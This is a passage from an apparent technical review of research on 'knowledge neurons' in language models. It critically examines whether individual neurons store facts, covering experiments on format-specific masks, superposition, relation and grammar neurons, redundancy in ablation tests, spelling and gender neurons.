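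But the control removed only one of the two pressures that push masks for different formats apart. Training still penalised a mask for affecting the same fact in other formats, as zeroing a shared component would. Suppose some neurons help the model recall "Paris" in every format, while others matter mainly for open questions. The penalty would steer an open-question mask away from the shared neurons even if they contributed more. Measuring how much the formats have in common would require masks trained only for necessity, sufficiency and sparsity.

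The same difficulty affects their argument against a shared store of facts. If each format had its own machinery for reading from such a store, they reason, damaging the store should affect the fact in every format, and damaging the machinery should affect every fact in that format. Zeroing the selected components had neither effect. But the masks were trained to avoid components with either effect, so such components could still exist in the model. The experiment does show that the model has components whose removal badly hurts one fact in one format and little else, which is hard to explain if all formats depend on a shared store alone.

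Another worry is that a flexible search through hundreds of thousands of neurons will always find something that fits. Elhelo and colleagues reply that they measured the results on wordings and facts that the search had not used. This rules out simple overfitting to the training prompts, but it doesn't show that the neurons naturally divide by format. One could test this by splitting the wordings of a single format into two groups and training a mask for each, with a penalty for affecting the other group. If this also produced separate masks, the separation would have little to do with formats. Elhelo and colleagues suggest a related experiment, searching for further sets of neurons within one format, and leave open how many sets a fact has.

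The separation is also less clean for formats in which the model has to recognise or judge an answer than for those in which it has to produce one. Their entanglement score, which is 0 when zeroing a mask's components destroys the target and affects nothing else, averaged 0.21 for recognising or judging and 0.11 for producing.

### Learning a fact in one format before another

If a model retrieves facts from the same store for every format, a fact it learns in one format should become available in every other format it can handle. Elhelo and colleagues tested this at 105 points in the training of OLMo-3-7B. They counted a fact as known in a format once the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They considered the model competent in a format once it knew at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

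The 7B model failed the test on 47.9% of the 1,031 fact–format pairs that allowed one. In these cases, it did not yet know the fact in the target format when it both knew the fact in another format and was competent in the target format. The failure rate for OLMo-3.1-32B was 50.3%. Raising the cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 barely changed the 7B model's rate, which became 49.2%, but lowered the larger model's to 33.5%.

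How often facts carried over to another format depended strongly on which format came first. Excluding true-or-false judgements as the target format, facts that the model could already produce carried over 40% to 90% of the time, compared with 3% to 42% for facts that it could only recognise or judge. Part of this difference could arise even if each fact is stored only once. A weak memory of Paris may be enough for the model to choose it over Hanoi and Sofia in a list, but not to produce the name unaided. Elhelo and colleagues likewise note that recognising an answer may require less knowledge than producing it.

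They also tested whether the log probability of a correct answer is the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, and found that it was not at any point in training. In the final 7B model, interactions between fact and format accounted for 23% of the variance, and differences between wordings within a format for 39%. But such interactions can also arise in a model that stores each fact only once, for all formats. Suppose the answer's logit is a fixed strength for the fact minus a fixed difficulty for the format. Raising the difficulty from 0 to 2 lowers the log probability by 0.11 for a fact of strength 4 but by 1.43 for a fact of strength 0, so the format's effect still depends on the fact. The mask experiments are therefore better evidence for separate components than the training results.

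### Reasoning before answering

Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers, lets the model state a fact in another form. For example, a model asked to choose a landmark's country from a list may first write a sentence saying where the landmark is. Elhelo and colleagues predicted that this would let the model work around damage to the components it uses for the question's format.

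In Gemma-2-9B, zeroing the components for a landmark's country in the question's format lowered accuracy by between 20% and 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Zeroing the components for whichever other format caused the largest drop lowered accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by between 11% and 31% for answers after reasoning. The other models and relations showed similar patterns.

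Elhelo and colleagues concluded that reasoning draws on the components for several formats. The recovery fits that conclusion well. The greater damage from switching off other formats' components is more ambiguous, because the model writes up to 200 tokens of reasoning in that state, and an error at any point can carry over into the answer. Zeroing the same number of components for unrelated facts, again with reasoning, would show how much of the loss comes from the longer text alone.

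## Whether neurons belong to one fact, and whether only one set will do

Dai and colleagues described the neurons they found in BERT as specific to their facts. This could mean that the neurons are exclusive, with each serving only one fact. Calling them *the* knowledge neurons of a fact also suggests that they are unique, meaning that no other set of neurons can express that fact.

Whether neurons serve only one fact is a separate question from whether other neurons could also produce that fact. Suppose that neurons a and b are each enough to make a model answer "Dublin", and that neither affects any other answer. Zeroing a alone then changes nothing, while zeroing both removes only this fact. Now suppose instead that only neuron c can produce "Dublin", but the model also needs c to answer that Ireland uses the euro. Zeroing c then removes both facts.

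### Why facts have to share neurons

Dai and colleagues' procedure cannot have given every fact its own set of neurons, because BERT has too few. It assigned an average of 4.13 neurons to each of 27,738 facts, or about 115,000 assignments across 36,864 neurons. Even if it had used every neuron equally often, each would have been assigned to about three facts. The low overlap between facts with different relations therefore cannot mean that each neuron belongs to only one fact.

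A network can still keep such facts apart by using combinations of neurons. Four neurons a, b, c and d form six pairs, so they can represent six facts if each fact activates a different pair, even though each neuron takes part in three facts. However, the facts can interfere with each other. If the facts for {a, b} and {c, d} are active together, all four neurons are on, just as they are for {a, c} and {b, d}. This interference rarely matters if the model rarely uses two of the facts at once.

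This arrangement is an example of superposition. In 2022, Elhage and other researchers proposed that networks represent more features than they have neurons, where a feature is any property of the input that the network tracks. Some features must then share neurons, and a neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, modelled which features get a neuron mostly to themselves. They ranked features by importance and assumed that the importance w of the feature at rank r falls as r^(−β), with β greater than 1. The isolation score s measures how far a single neuron is dominated by that feature. With N neurons, the best allocation maximises

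Σ wᵣ log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σ sᵣ ≤ κN,

where κ is a constant. The logarithm means that making a neuron purer helps less the purer it already is. At the optimum, a little more isolation is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so wᵣ/(1 + sᵣ) is constant across those features. It follows that

sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1

up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Putting this into the budget shows that r₀ grows as N^(1/β). If β is 2, a model with four times as many neurons isolates only twice as many features, and leaves the rest mixed.

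To test the model, Dravid and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in independently trained networks, assuming that two networks are more likely to isolate the same feature than to mix features in the same way. They ran pairs of networks on about 10 million tokens and matched two neurons if each one's activations correlated more strongly with the other's than with those of any other neuron in the other network. The networks came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had up to 30 billion parameters. The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. If the number of neurons rose from 40,000 to 2 million, the matched share would therefore fall to between 14% and 31% of its initial value.

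Matched neurons also became more selective in larger models, judging by how strongly their output vectors favoured a small set of tokens. The average for unmatched neurons on this measure stayed near zero. One matched neuron in Pythia-6.9B responds to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection covering several programming languages, and achieved an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.98 out of 1. An unmatched neuron that also responds to JavaScript reached only 0.09, against 0.06 for random selection.

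Larger models have more neurons that respond to one thing, but these make up a smaller share of the total. This gives limited support to knowledge neurons, because JavaScript is a broad and common topic. A single fact about a country matters much less for predicting text, and on this account it would be among the last features to get its own neuron. But the averages don't rule out a few neurons for single facts, and a neuron that isolates a fact in only one of the two networks would count as unmatched.

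### Neurons, learned features and circuits

Because of superposition, many researchers have switched from studying neurons to studying learned features. They usually find these features with a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites one of the model's vectors as a sum of a few features from a much longer list. In principle, a feature could belong to one fact even if no neuron does.

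Arora and colleagues point out that learned features only approximate the original vectors and leave an error that nobody can interpret. One feature can also split into several or absorb part of another, so learned features can be polysemantic too. After switching to the RelP attribution score, Arora and colleagues needed about as few neurons as learned features to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's choice in verb agreement. They also studied a question that requires going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

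This is good evidence that neurons are a workable unit for explaining a single answer, but it is little evidence about whether each neuron belongs to only one fact. In the example with six facts, two neurons are enough to explain any one fact, although every neuron serves three. Exclusivity also matters less for a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them, because a particular combination can identify a fact even if other circuits reuse each part. The masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained fit this picture, since zeroing a whole set damaged one fact and largely spared others, though training had selected the sets to have this effect.

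### Neurons for relations

A model could use a neuron found for Dublin to answer every question about a capital. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, searched for such neurons in Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, using 12 relations with more than 300 facts each. For each relation, they took the prompts that the model answered correctly and four times as many prompts about other relations. They averaged each neuron's output over the tokens of a prompt and kept the 3,000 neurons whose averages best separated the two groups.

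Their definition of a neuron is broader than usual, since it covers the outputs of all three matrices in a gated layer. By this count Llama-2-7B has 835,584 neurons instead of 352,256, and 3,000 is about 0.4% of them. Some of these "neurons" are coordinates of the layer's output, and there is little reason to expect any one of those to mean anything by itself.

Zeroing a relation's 3,000 neurons lowered accuracy for most relations on 50 facts whose subjects had not appeared in the search, while zeroing 3,000 random neurons made little difference, so the relation's neurons don't depend on particular subjects. Liu and colleagues found these neurons with English prompts, but zeroing them also lowered accuracy in most cases when the questions were in German, Spanish, French, Chinese or Japanese.

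But the neurons were not exclusive to their relations either. The sets for a person's father and mother had 2,053 neurons in common, perhaps because the two relations share many subjects. The sets for a person's occupation and an athlete's position had 297 in common, although those relations share almost no subjects. Two random sets would have about 11 in common. Zeroing the neurons for a person's sport worsened answers about playing positions, but not the reverse. When Liu and colleagues zeroed the neurons for any one of five other relations in the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers rose.

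Overlap did not predict these effects well, and some relations that shared many neurons hardly affected each other. One reason may be that Liu and colleagues chose neurons by how well their activations distinguish a relation, without checking whether those neurons affect the model's answer.

In *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Hirlimann, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), including three of the original authors, re-examined the method. They found that the number of relevant neurons varies between relations, so a fixed 3,000 does not suit them all, and that the results depend on which internal signal the search uses. They also concluded that the entanglement between relations is structural and not caused by shared subjects. Choosing better test facts would therefore not separate the relations cleanly.

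Part of the difficulty is that a dataset's categories may not match the model's. In the original study, zeroing the neurons for "which company makes this product" had only a moderate effect, which Hirlimann and colleagues attribute to the variety of products in that category. Zeroing had a much stronger effect when they restricted the category to cars and their makers. So neurons can look exclusive or shared depending on how narrow the categories are.

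Research on linear maps supports the idea that relations share machinery. For many relations, a single linear map can turn a model's vector for a subject into a prediction of the object. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation and found that the maps extract broad properties that recur across relations, rather than distinct relations. The maps are fitted to the model from outside, so the result is not direct evidence about neurons.

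These experiments suggest why a neuron found for one fact often affects others, and why comparing a fact only with facts from other relations makes its neurons look more exclusive to it than they are. However, none of them repeats in a larger model Dai and colleagues' measurement of how much the neurons for individual facts overlap.

### Degenerate knowledge neurons

In biology, a system is degenerate if structurally different parts can perform the same function while each also does other things. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* applied the term to knowledge neurons in 2023, but limited each interchangeable set to two neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking Factual Knowledge*, removed that limit. They define a fact's degenerate knowledge neurons as a collection of sets, B₁ to Bₛ, drawn from its knowledge neurons, such that

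- activating any one of the sets gives the answer about the same probability as activating all of them, and
- suppressing all the sets makes the answer far less probable.

More than one degenerate set can express the same fact, and each set can also help express other facts. In one illustration, two sets can each express the same fact about COVID-19, while one also helps express what the capital of China is and the other what the capital of the United States is.

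To find the sets, Chen and colleagues group a fact's knowledge neurons by how strongly they are connected. The distance between two neurons in adjacent layers is 1/|w|, where w is the weight of their connection. For neurons further apart, it is the length of the shortest path through other knowledge neurons. They then raise a threshold from zero, and neurons join a cluster once the threshold exceeds the distance between them. Suppose a and b are at distance 1, c is at distance 2 from b, and d is at distance 6 from b. The cluster {a, b} forms at 1 and lasts for 1 unit, until c joins at 2. The cluster {a, b, c} then lasts for 4 units, until d joins at 6. They keep clusters that last more than half as long as the longest-lived one and, of these, only those that give the answer a probability of at least 0.3 when active.

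These distances simplify the network considerably. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore the sign of a connection, so a neuron that strongly inhibits another counts as close to it. Their paths also run from layer to layer through other knowledge neurons, whereas in a transformer any neuron can affect all later layers directly through the residual stream.

They tested the method on GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b with TempLAMA, a dataset of facts that change over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. For each fact, they suppressed one set after another and recorded the relative fall in the answer's probability. The fall generally stayed below 20% while at least one set remained active, then jumped to between about 40% and 60% when none did. To compare methods, they subtracted the average of the earlier falls from the final fall, then divided the result by the standard deviation of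 the earlier falls. For facts with only two sets there is no standard deviation, so they used the difference in percentage points.

Averaging these two kinds of number hides part of the result. The table gives the published averages and, below them, averages recalculated to exclude facts with only two sets.

| | GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| New method, published average | 26.8 | 11.6 |
| Best other clustering method, published average | 8.7 | 10.5 |
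| New method, three or more sets | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| Best other clustering method, three or more sets | 10.5 | 5.3 |

The method's lead in LLaMA2-7b is about twofold once the numbers are comparable, although it seems small at first. The score is still a rough guide, because it becomes very large whenever the earlier falls are nearly equal. For example, falls of 5%, 7% and 50% give a score of 44, while falls of 5%, 15% and 50% give 8.

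The jump shows that a fact's neurons can partly replace one another, but not that the model holds several copies of the fact. The two redundant neurons in the earlier logit example would pass the test even if both only amplified an answer that an earlier layer had already found. The experiment also covers only half of the definition, since it does not measure how the sets affect other facts. Even with every set suppressed, the answer typically kept about half of its probability, so other parts of the model must support it too.

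Chen and colleagues also trained all of a model's parameters on altered facts. More than 80% of the degenerate neurons were among those that changed most, compared with 61% of knowledge neurons in GPT-2 and 52% in LLaMA2-7b. Some of this overlap is expected, because active neurons tend to have both higher attribution scores and larger training updates. In LLaMA2-7b, training only the degenerate neurons gave an average accuracy of 63.8% on new facts, old facts and rewordings, compared with 56.0% for training all parameters. The gain came mainly from better accuracy on old facts.

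They then garbled questions by replacing, adding or deleting a token. Garbling a question reduced the answer's probability by roughly 30% to 50% when the degenerate neurons were suppressed, a larger drop than when other knowledge neurons were suppressed. This would make sense if interchangeable sets of neurons act as backups when the input is faulty.

### Testing every subset of twelve neurons

In a 2026 essay, the interpretability company Goodfire described an experiment with a riddle about *The Lion King*. Qwen3-32B correctly answered "Scar", but answered "Simba" after 18 neurons were removed. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. Yavuz asked how many of the neurons are necessary and whether other neurons would work as well, which such a demonstration does not show. A group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, so all of them can be tested.

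The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model must get from the film to Simba, the bridge, and then from Simba to Scar. Yavuz wrote 20 such chains and kept those that each model could solve. For each chain, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Simba. This replacement is called patching. The answer counts as flipped if the bridge's logit rises above that of the correct answer.

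| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Flipped by patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint flipping subsets | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A few of the neurons were usually enough to flip the answer, and in 17 of the 28 flipped chains, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could do so. These counts cover only the 12 selected neurons, so a chain without two such subsets may still have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

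Disjoint subsets seem more likely to exist when the model is less confident. Yavuz measured confidence by the margin, the correct answer's logit minus the bridge's. Disjoint subsets existed in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off after seeing some of the data, but the pattern is expected if the neurons' effects add up. If four neurons each lower the margin by 2, any two can overcome a margin of 3, so the four can be split into two disjoint pairs. A margin of 5 requires three of the four neurons, and any two sets of three overlap. The effects did roughly add up, although subsets tended to lower the margin by somewhat less than the sum of their neurons' individual effects.

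Yavuz's disjoint subsets are not degenerate sets. Disturbing one of two degenerate sets does little harm because the other still supports the answer, whereas disturbing either of Yavuz's subsets was enough to change the answer. The comparison is imperfect because patching also promotes the bridge, but the experiment mainly shows that there are several ways to break an answer, without showing that there are several ways to recall it.

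The evidence that these neurons belong to one fact is mixed. The 12 neurons had nearly the same effects when Yavuz reworded the question. In other chains, patching the same neurons from that chain's own first question closed only 9% to 18% of the margin in the median case, compared with more than 150% in the original chain. But patching them with activations from an unrelated two-step question closed 85% to 92% of the margin, so much of the effect may come from disrupting the answer, regardless of what the new activations contain. In the simpler test on capitals in Qwen3-0.6B, the same neuron in layer 14 had the strongest effect for all ten countries, so it was not exclusive to one fact.

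### Alternative paths through the layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for redundancy among whole layers. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly. For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they asked which layers have to process Merkel's name for the model to answer "German".

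They first found the earliest layer after which the name needs no further processing, by copying the name's vector from one layer into all later layers and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. Next, they looked for earlier layers to skip. They fed the name's initial vector straight into the latest layer that still led to "German", then did the same with that layer's output. The skipped layers received the vectors for Bill Gates, so they could not supply anything about Merkel. The resulting sequence of layers, called a path, is enough to produce the answer. They then ran a second search for alternative paths, which could end at any depth.

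| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average length of main path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average last layer, main path | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average last layer, alternative path | 13.9 | 18.1 |

So most facts have more than one path. Alternative paths usually skip many layers, but most of the main paths in LLaMA don't skip any. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer.

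This evidence is about layers rather than individual neurons. Each layer of LLaMA 3.1 8B contains 14,336 feed-forward neurons as well as attention heads, and two paths count as different even if they share some layers. A fact could therefore have several paths and still depend on one small set of neurons in a layer that all of them use. The experiment also changed vectors at the name's position, whereas most searches for knowledge neurons look at the last token.

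Hochman and colleagues also leave open whether the models ever use the alternative paths in normal operation. Some of the paths' properties depend on the test. When the skipped layers received an earlier vector for Merkel instead of the one for Gates, the average alternative path in LLaMA ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9. The model can evidently produce the answer in more than one way when researchers force it to, which complicates any test that disables one component at a time.

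### What redundancy does to ablation tests

Zeroing a neuron that normally contributes to the answer may have almost no effect if other neurons can make the same contribution. A weak effect therefore shows only that the model can do without that neuron when the rest of the network is intact.

The experiments on relations show that such a result can be misleading. Liu and colleagues picked out 103 prompts that Llama-2-7B answered correctly with a relation's top 1,000 neurons switched off, but not with the top 3,000 off. When they switched off only the additional 2,000, the model still answered 78 of the 103 correctly. For those 78 prompts, switching off either group alone would suggest that the group plays no part, although the model fails when both are off.

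Saturation is one cause of this, and self-repair is another. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the hydra effect, in which later layers of a language model change their behaviour to compensate for a disabled one. Saturation and self-repair can look identical in an ordinary ablation test. One could tell them apart by zeroing a neuron while holding all other activations at their original values. This prevents self-repair, so if the answer still barely changes, the other neurons were already providing enough support.

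Redundancy can also distort the choice of neurons before any ablation. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) used a sparse selection method to find neurons in Gemma 3 4B that are associated with false answers. Such a method tends to pick one neuron from a group whose activations rise and fall together and drop the rest, so a neuron's absence from the list is not evidence that it is irrelevant. The paper warns that the neurons it names may only represent larger clusters.

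The remedy is to test neurons in combination, including with their possible substitutes switched off. But the number of combinations doubles with each added neuron. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, whereas Yu and Ananiadou selected 100 feed-forward neurons for each prompt, which have about 10³⁰ subsets. For groups of that size, researchers can only test a sample.

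## Whether the neurons store facts or only influence word choice

The experiments of Dai and colleagues measured how much knowledge neurons influence a model's answers. To conclude from this that the neurons store facts, one needs an argument along these lines:

1. A neuron with a high attribution score for an answer helps the model give that answer.
2. If zeroing the neuron makes the answer less probable, the model needs the neuron to give it.
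3. If the model needs the neuron for one fact and not for others, the neuron holds that fact.

Later experiments have found exceptions at every step. Several of these experiments apply the method to things other than relational facts, such as grammar, spelling and gender.

### High scores in the last layer of GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* zeroed the high-scoring neurons in the last feed-forward layer of the smallest GPT-2, and this raised the correct answer's probability by 8 points on average. The probability rose on 17 of the 20 prompts, by as much as 24.3 points, and fell noticeably on only one. The highest-scoring neurons in this layer therefore mostly lower the probability of the correct answer.

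Many of them are among the layer's 27 routing neurons. Balogh (2026) had already identified eight of the 27 in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, seven that are active on most tokens and one that is active mostly when those seven are not. *Darkness Visible*, by the same author, describes all 27. Five push the prediction towards words such as "the" and "in", and ten others suppress unsuitable candidates. After "The capital of France is", the word "the" competes with "Paris", so removing neurons that promote "the" can make "Paris" more likely. The paper compares the neurons to highway signs, which direct traffic without containing the places they name, and objects that integrated gradients "conflates influence with storage".

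The residual stream often predicts the answer before it enters this layer. For "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", it already predicts "moon". The five neurons then move the prediction towards "the", and the rest of the layer moves it back. Ten of 12 prompts followed this pattern. In another test, on 160 factual prompts, *Darkness Visible* added up the outputs of the layer's other 3,040 or so neurons and left out the rest of the residual stream. The correct answer reached the top ten on only 18 prompts, some of which leave little choice, such as "300,000 km per" (second). None of the 15 capitals reached the top ten.

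The paper concludes that attention supplies the facts and that this layer only adjusts the prediction. But the residual stream also contains the outputs of 11 earlier feed-forward layers, any of which could have supplied "moon", and the paper accepts that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model promote correct answers. *ACE* (2025), which studied multi-step reasoning questions, likewise concluded that the final layers mainly produce the output and are not a model's main store of knowledge. The last layer of a decoder may therefore be a poor place to look for stored facts, although Dai and colleagues found most of BERT's knowledge neurons near the top.

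The 8-point rise may also have little to do with the neurons' high scores. In ordinary text, at least five of the seven common neurons are active on 89% of tokens. On those tokens, the layer as a whole lowers the probability of the correct next token by 0.4 to 2 points on average. Zeroing 20 other active neurons might therefore make the answer more likely too.

*Darkness Visible* tests only one layer of one small model and describes no refinement step. Refinement would probably not have removed these neurons, since a neuron that ranks high for 16 unrelated facts should also rank high for different wordings of one fact. The paper does not establish whether BERT's knowledge neurons are of the same kind.

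A neuron can also help the correct answer without storing any information about it. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) found neurons in the last layer of several models, including LLaMA2 7B, that change how confident the model is but rarely change which token comes first. Some of them write to directions that have almost no effect through the output matrix, and act by changing how strongly the final normalisation step scales all the scores. Suppose "Dublin" leads its only rival by 2 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.881. A neuron that increases all differences between scores by half raises the lead to 3 and the probability to 0.953. It gets an attribution score of about 0.07 for "Dublin" and would get the same score for any other answer with the same lead.

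### Grammar neurons in BERT

Niu and colleagues tested whether Dai and colleagues' method finds anything particular to facts. They applied it to BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which changing one word makes a grammatical sentence ungrammatical, such as "Carl cures those horses" and "Carl cures that horses". They took 283 combinations of a determiner ("this", "that", "these" or "those") and a noun, put each into 1,000 different sentences, and searched for neurons that help BERT predict the determiner. They kept the original thresholds and refinement step.

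Two neurons stood out. One, in the tenth of BERT's 12 layers, passed the test for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". The other, in the eleventh layer, passed for 93% of the combinations with "this" and 75% of those with "that", and for no plural ones. (An appendix gives 88% and 81%.)

This exposes a weakness in the refinement step, which is meant to remove such neurons. A purely grammatical neuron remained after a comparison of 1,000 sentences because all of them required a plural determiner. Different wordings of a fact also share grammatical requirements. For example, every prompt for Ireland's capital requires a singular proper noun, so the step cannot remove a neuron that promotes singular proper nouns.

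Zeroing the plural neuron lowered the probability of plural words not used in the search, such as "two" and "several", and raised that of most singular ones. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but is not grammatically plural, since "scattered rioting" is correct. The probabilities of "any", "all" and "unified" shifted slightly as well. The neuron's effect therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together, which only approximately matches the grammatical rule.

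These shifts rarely changed BERT's choice. BERT preferred the correct determiner in 97.1% to 100% of cases before zeroing, depending on the type of sentence, and in 94.4% to 96.9% afterwards. The largest drop was 5.2 percentage points. The neurons influence the choice, but BERT can nearly always choose correctly without them. The test is demanding because it removes only one or two neurons from a model that is almost always right, and the other neurons may be enough to support the correct choice.

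Zeroing the neurons for verb agreement had a weaker effect in LLaMA-2-7B than in GPT-2. Niu and colleagues attribute this to each neuron being relatively less important in a larger model. Their lists for LLaMA-2-7B also contain a neuron that is hard to describe in grammatical terms, because it appears for singular nouns, for "himself" and for plural verbs. These words may be linked by the lack of a final -s, as in "horse", "himself" and "crumple". If so, the neuron promotes a type of word form rather than a grammatical number.

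### How localised facts and grammar are

To compare grammar with facts, Niu and colleagues measured how consistently the same neurons score highly across prompts. They counted the neurons that passed the cut on at least 70% of prompts, and recorded how far they had to move that share to get between two and five neurons. They also introduced a measure that needs no threshold. For n prompts, they scaled each prompt's list of attribution scores to length 1, made these lists the columns of a matrix, and computed

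R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1),

where σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value. R² is 1 if all the lists are proportional to each other and 0 if they are all at right angles. For two prompts, it is simply the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between their lists.

The table gives the range of averages over 34 ParaRel relations and over the types of determiner sentence (eight for BERT and four for the decoders). In the four types that work for decoders, the model predicts the noun from the determiner.

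| | BERT | GPT-2 | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons found on 70% of prompts, grammar | 1.9–9.8 | 0.1–1.3 | 3.4–4.9 |
| Neurons found on 70% of prompts, facts | 0.2–29.0 | 1.5–42.1 | 0.04–18.1 |
| Share of prompts that leaves two to five neurons, grammar | 62–78% | 45–62% | 44–48% |
| Share of prompts that leaves two to five neurons, facts | 52–96% | 65–95% | 36–80% |
| R², grammar | 0.55–0.67 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.24–0.48 |
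| R², facts | 0.21–0.87 | 0.27–0.76 | 0.16–0.80 |

In the published table, the neuron counts for BERT and GPT-2 are in alphabetical order, with 10.5 before 2.0. This suggests that the columns were sorted separately from the names of the relations, so only the ranges of the counts are safe to use.

In BERT, grammar scores within the range for facts on all three measures of localisation, and the neurons for both lie in the same upper layers. Niu and colleagues interpret this as evidence that one mechanism handles both. The results for LLaMA-2-7B are consistent with that interpretation, but in GPT-2 even the least localised factual relation scores higher than the most localised type of grammar on every measure. The claim that facts are no more localised than grammar therefore holds for two of the three models.

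### Token patterns or knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge, because the neurons rarely determine the answer and their activity follows word co-occurrence. They also found that editing a fact often fails to change the model's answer when the statement is reversed or uses a synonym.

The grammar results do not establish this conclusion. A mechanism that stores grammatical patterns might also store facts, and the key-value interpretation of feed-forward layers has always covered more than facts. Finding grammar neurons with grammar prompts does not show that the neurons found for capitals encode grammar. The distinction between co-occurrence and knowledge is also less clear than it seems, because a language model learns that Dublin is the capital of Ireland from texts in which those words occur together.

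The disagreement is partly about what a system must be able to do with a fact before it counts as knowing it. A narrower, empirical question is whether the neurons found for Ireland's capital contain any information about Ireland. The plural neuron works for many different nouns, so it cannot contain much information about any one of them. A neuron found for Ireland's capital could be just as general.

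### Spelling neurons

Spelling is a useful test case because, for a language model, it resembles factual knowledge. The model receives a word such as "language" as a single token, so it must learn which letters the token contains.

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, used the attribution score of Dai and colleagues to look for neurons behind the ability to spell words letter by letter in LLaMA3-8B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and the similarly sized Amber. Each prompt showed three words with their letters spaced out, followed by a new word to spell. For each of 1,000 words and each letter position, they took the highest-scoring 1% of neurons, which is about 4,600 in LLaMA3-8B. They called a neuron a knowledge neuron for a letter position if it was in the top 1% for at least 75% of the words.

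Such neurons cannot store the spelling of particular words. The third letter is k in "token" and n in "language", and no letter comes third in close to 75% of words. A neuron that scores highly for the third letter of most words must do something more general, such as promoting single letters or tracking the position in the word.

Yet zeroing LLaMA3-8B's top 100 neurons for the third or a later letter lowered accuracy substantially, though doing the same for either of the first two letters had only a modest effect. A model can therefore depend on neurons for spelling even though the information about each word's letters must come from elsewhere. Citing Niu and colleagues, Hiraoka and Inui caution that such methods do not fully explain a model's knowledge.

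The original method compares wordings of a single fact, so it could keep a neuron for that fact alone. But *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) also uses the method to find neurons for what models know about social bias. The method returns the highest-scoring neurons for any prompts it is given, so the subject of the prompts alone does not establish what the neurons do.

### Gender facts and gender stereotypes

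Veloso and Schütze tested how specific such neurons are by comparing two kinds of prompt. In factual prompts, the gender follows from the meaning of a word or from a name, as in "The sister identifies as". In stereotyped prompts, only a stereotype suggests the gender, as in "The nurse identifies as". They used stereotyped prompts to locate neurons, then changed these neurons and checked the effect on both kinds of prompt.

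The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B preferred the expected gender to the alternatives.

| Neurons changed | Stereotyped prompts | Factual prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 100% |
| Top 10, set to zero | 77.5% | 98.9% |
| Top 50, set to zero | 52.5% | 89.6% |
| Top 50, set to their average | 68.8% | 98.9% |
| Top 50 of those found only for stereotypes, set to zero | 78.8% | 100% |

Zeroing 50 neurons weakened the stereotypes but also damaged the model's handling of words such as "sister". Zeroing 50 random neurons changed the probabilities by at most 0.02 percentage points, so the effect depended on which neurons were zeroed. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed only neurons that belonged to stereotyped prompts and not to factual ones, no prediction changed, so the neurons responsible for the effect were not specific to stereotypes.

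Part of the damage in Llama comes from setting the neurons' activations to zero. When they were set to their averages instead, the model still got 98.9% of the factual prompts right. This resembles the constant signal that Yavuz found in Qwen3. In OLMo 7B, however, setting the top 50 neurons to their averages lowered accuracy on factual prompts from 98.9% to 73.1%, so the overlap between facts and stereotypes does not depend entirely on using zero.

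Some of the neurons affect word choice even more generally. Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons in OLMo and examined the ten most probable next tokens for a set of stereotyped prompts that called for "he" or "she". The number of personal pronouns among these tokens fell from 308 to 130, while the number of base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344. The neurons had evidently made OLMo more likely to produce a pronoun at all, as well as influencing the pronoun's gender.

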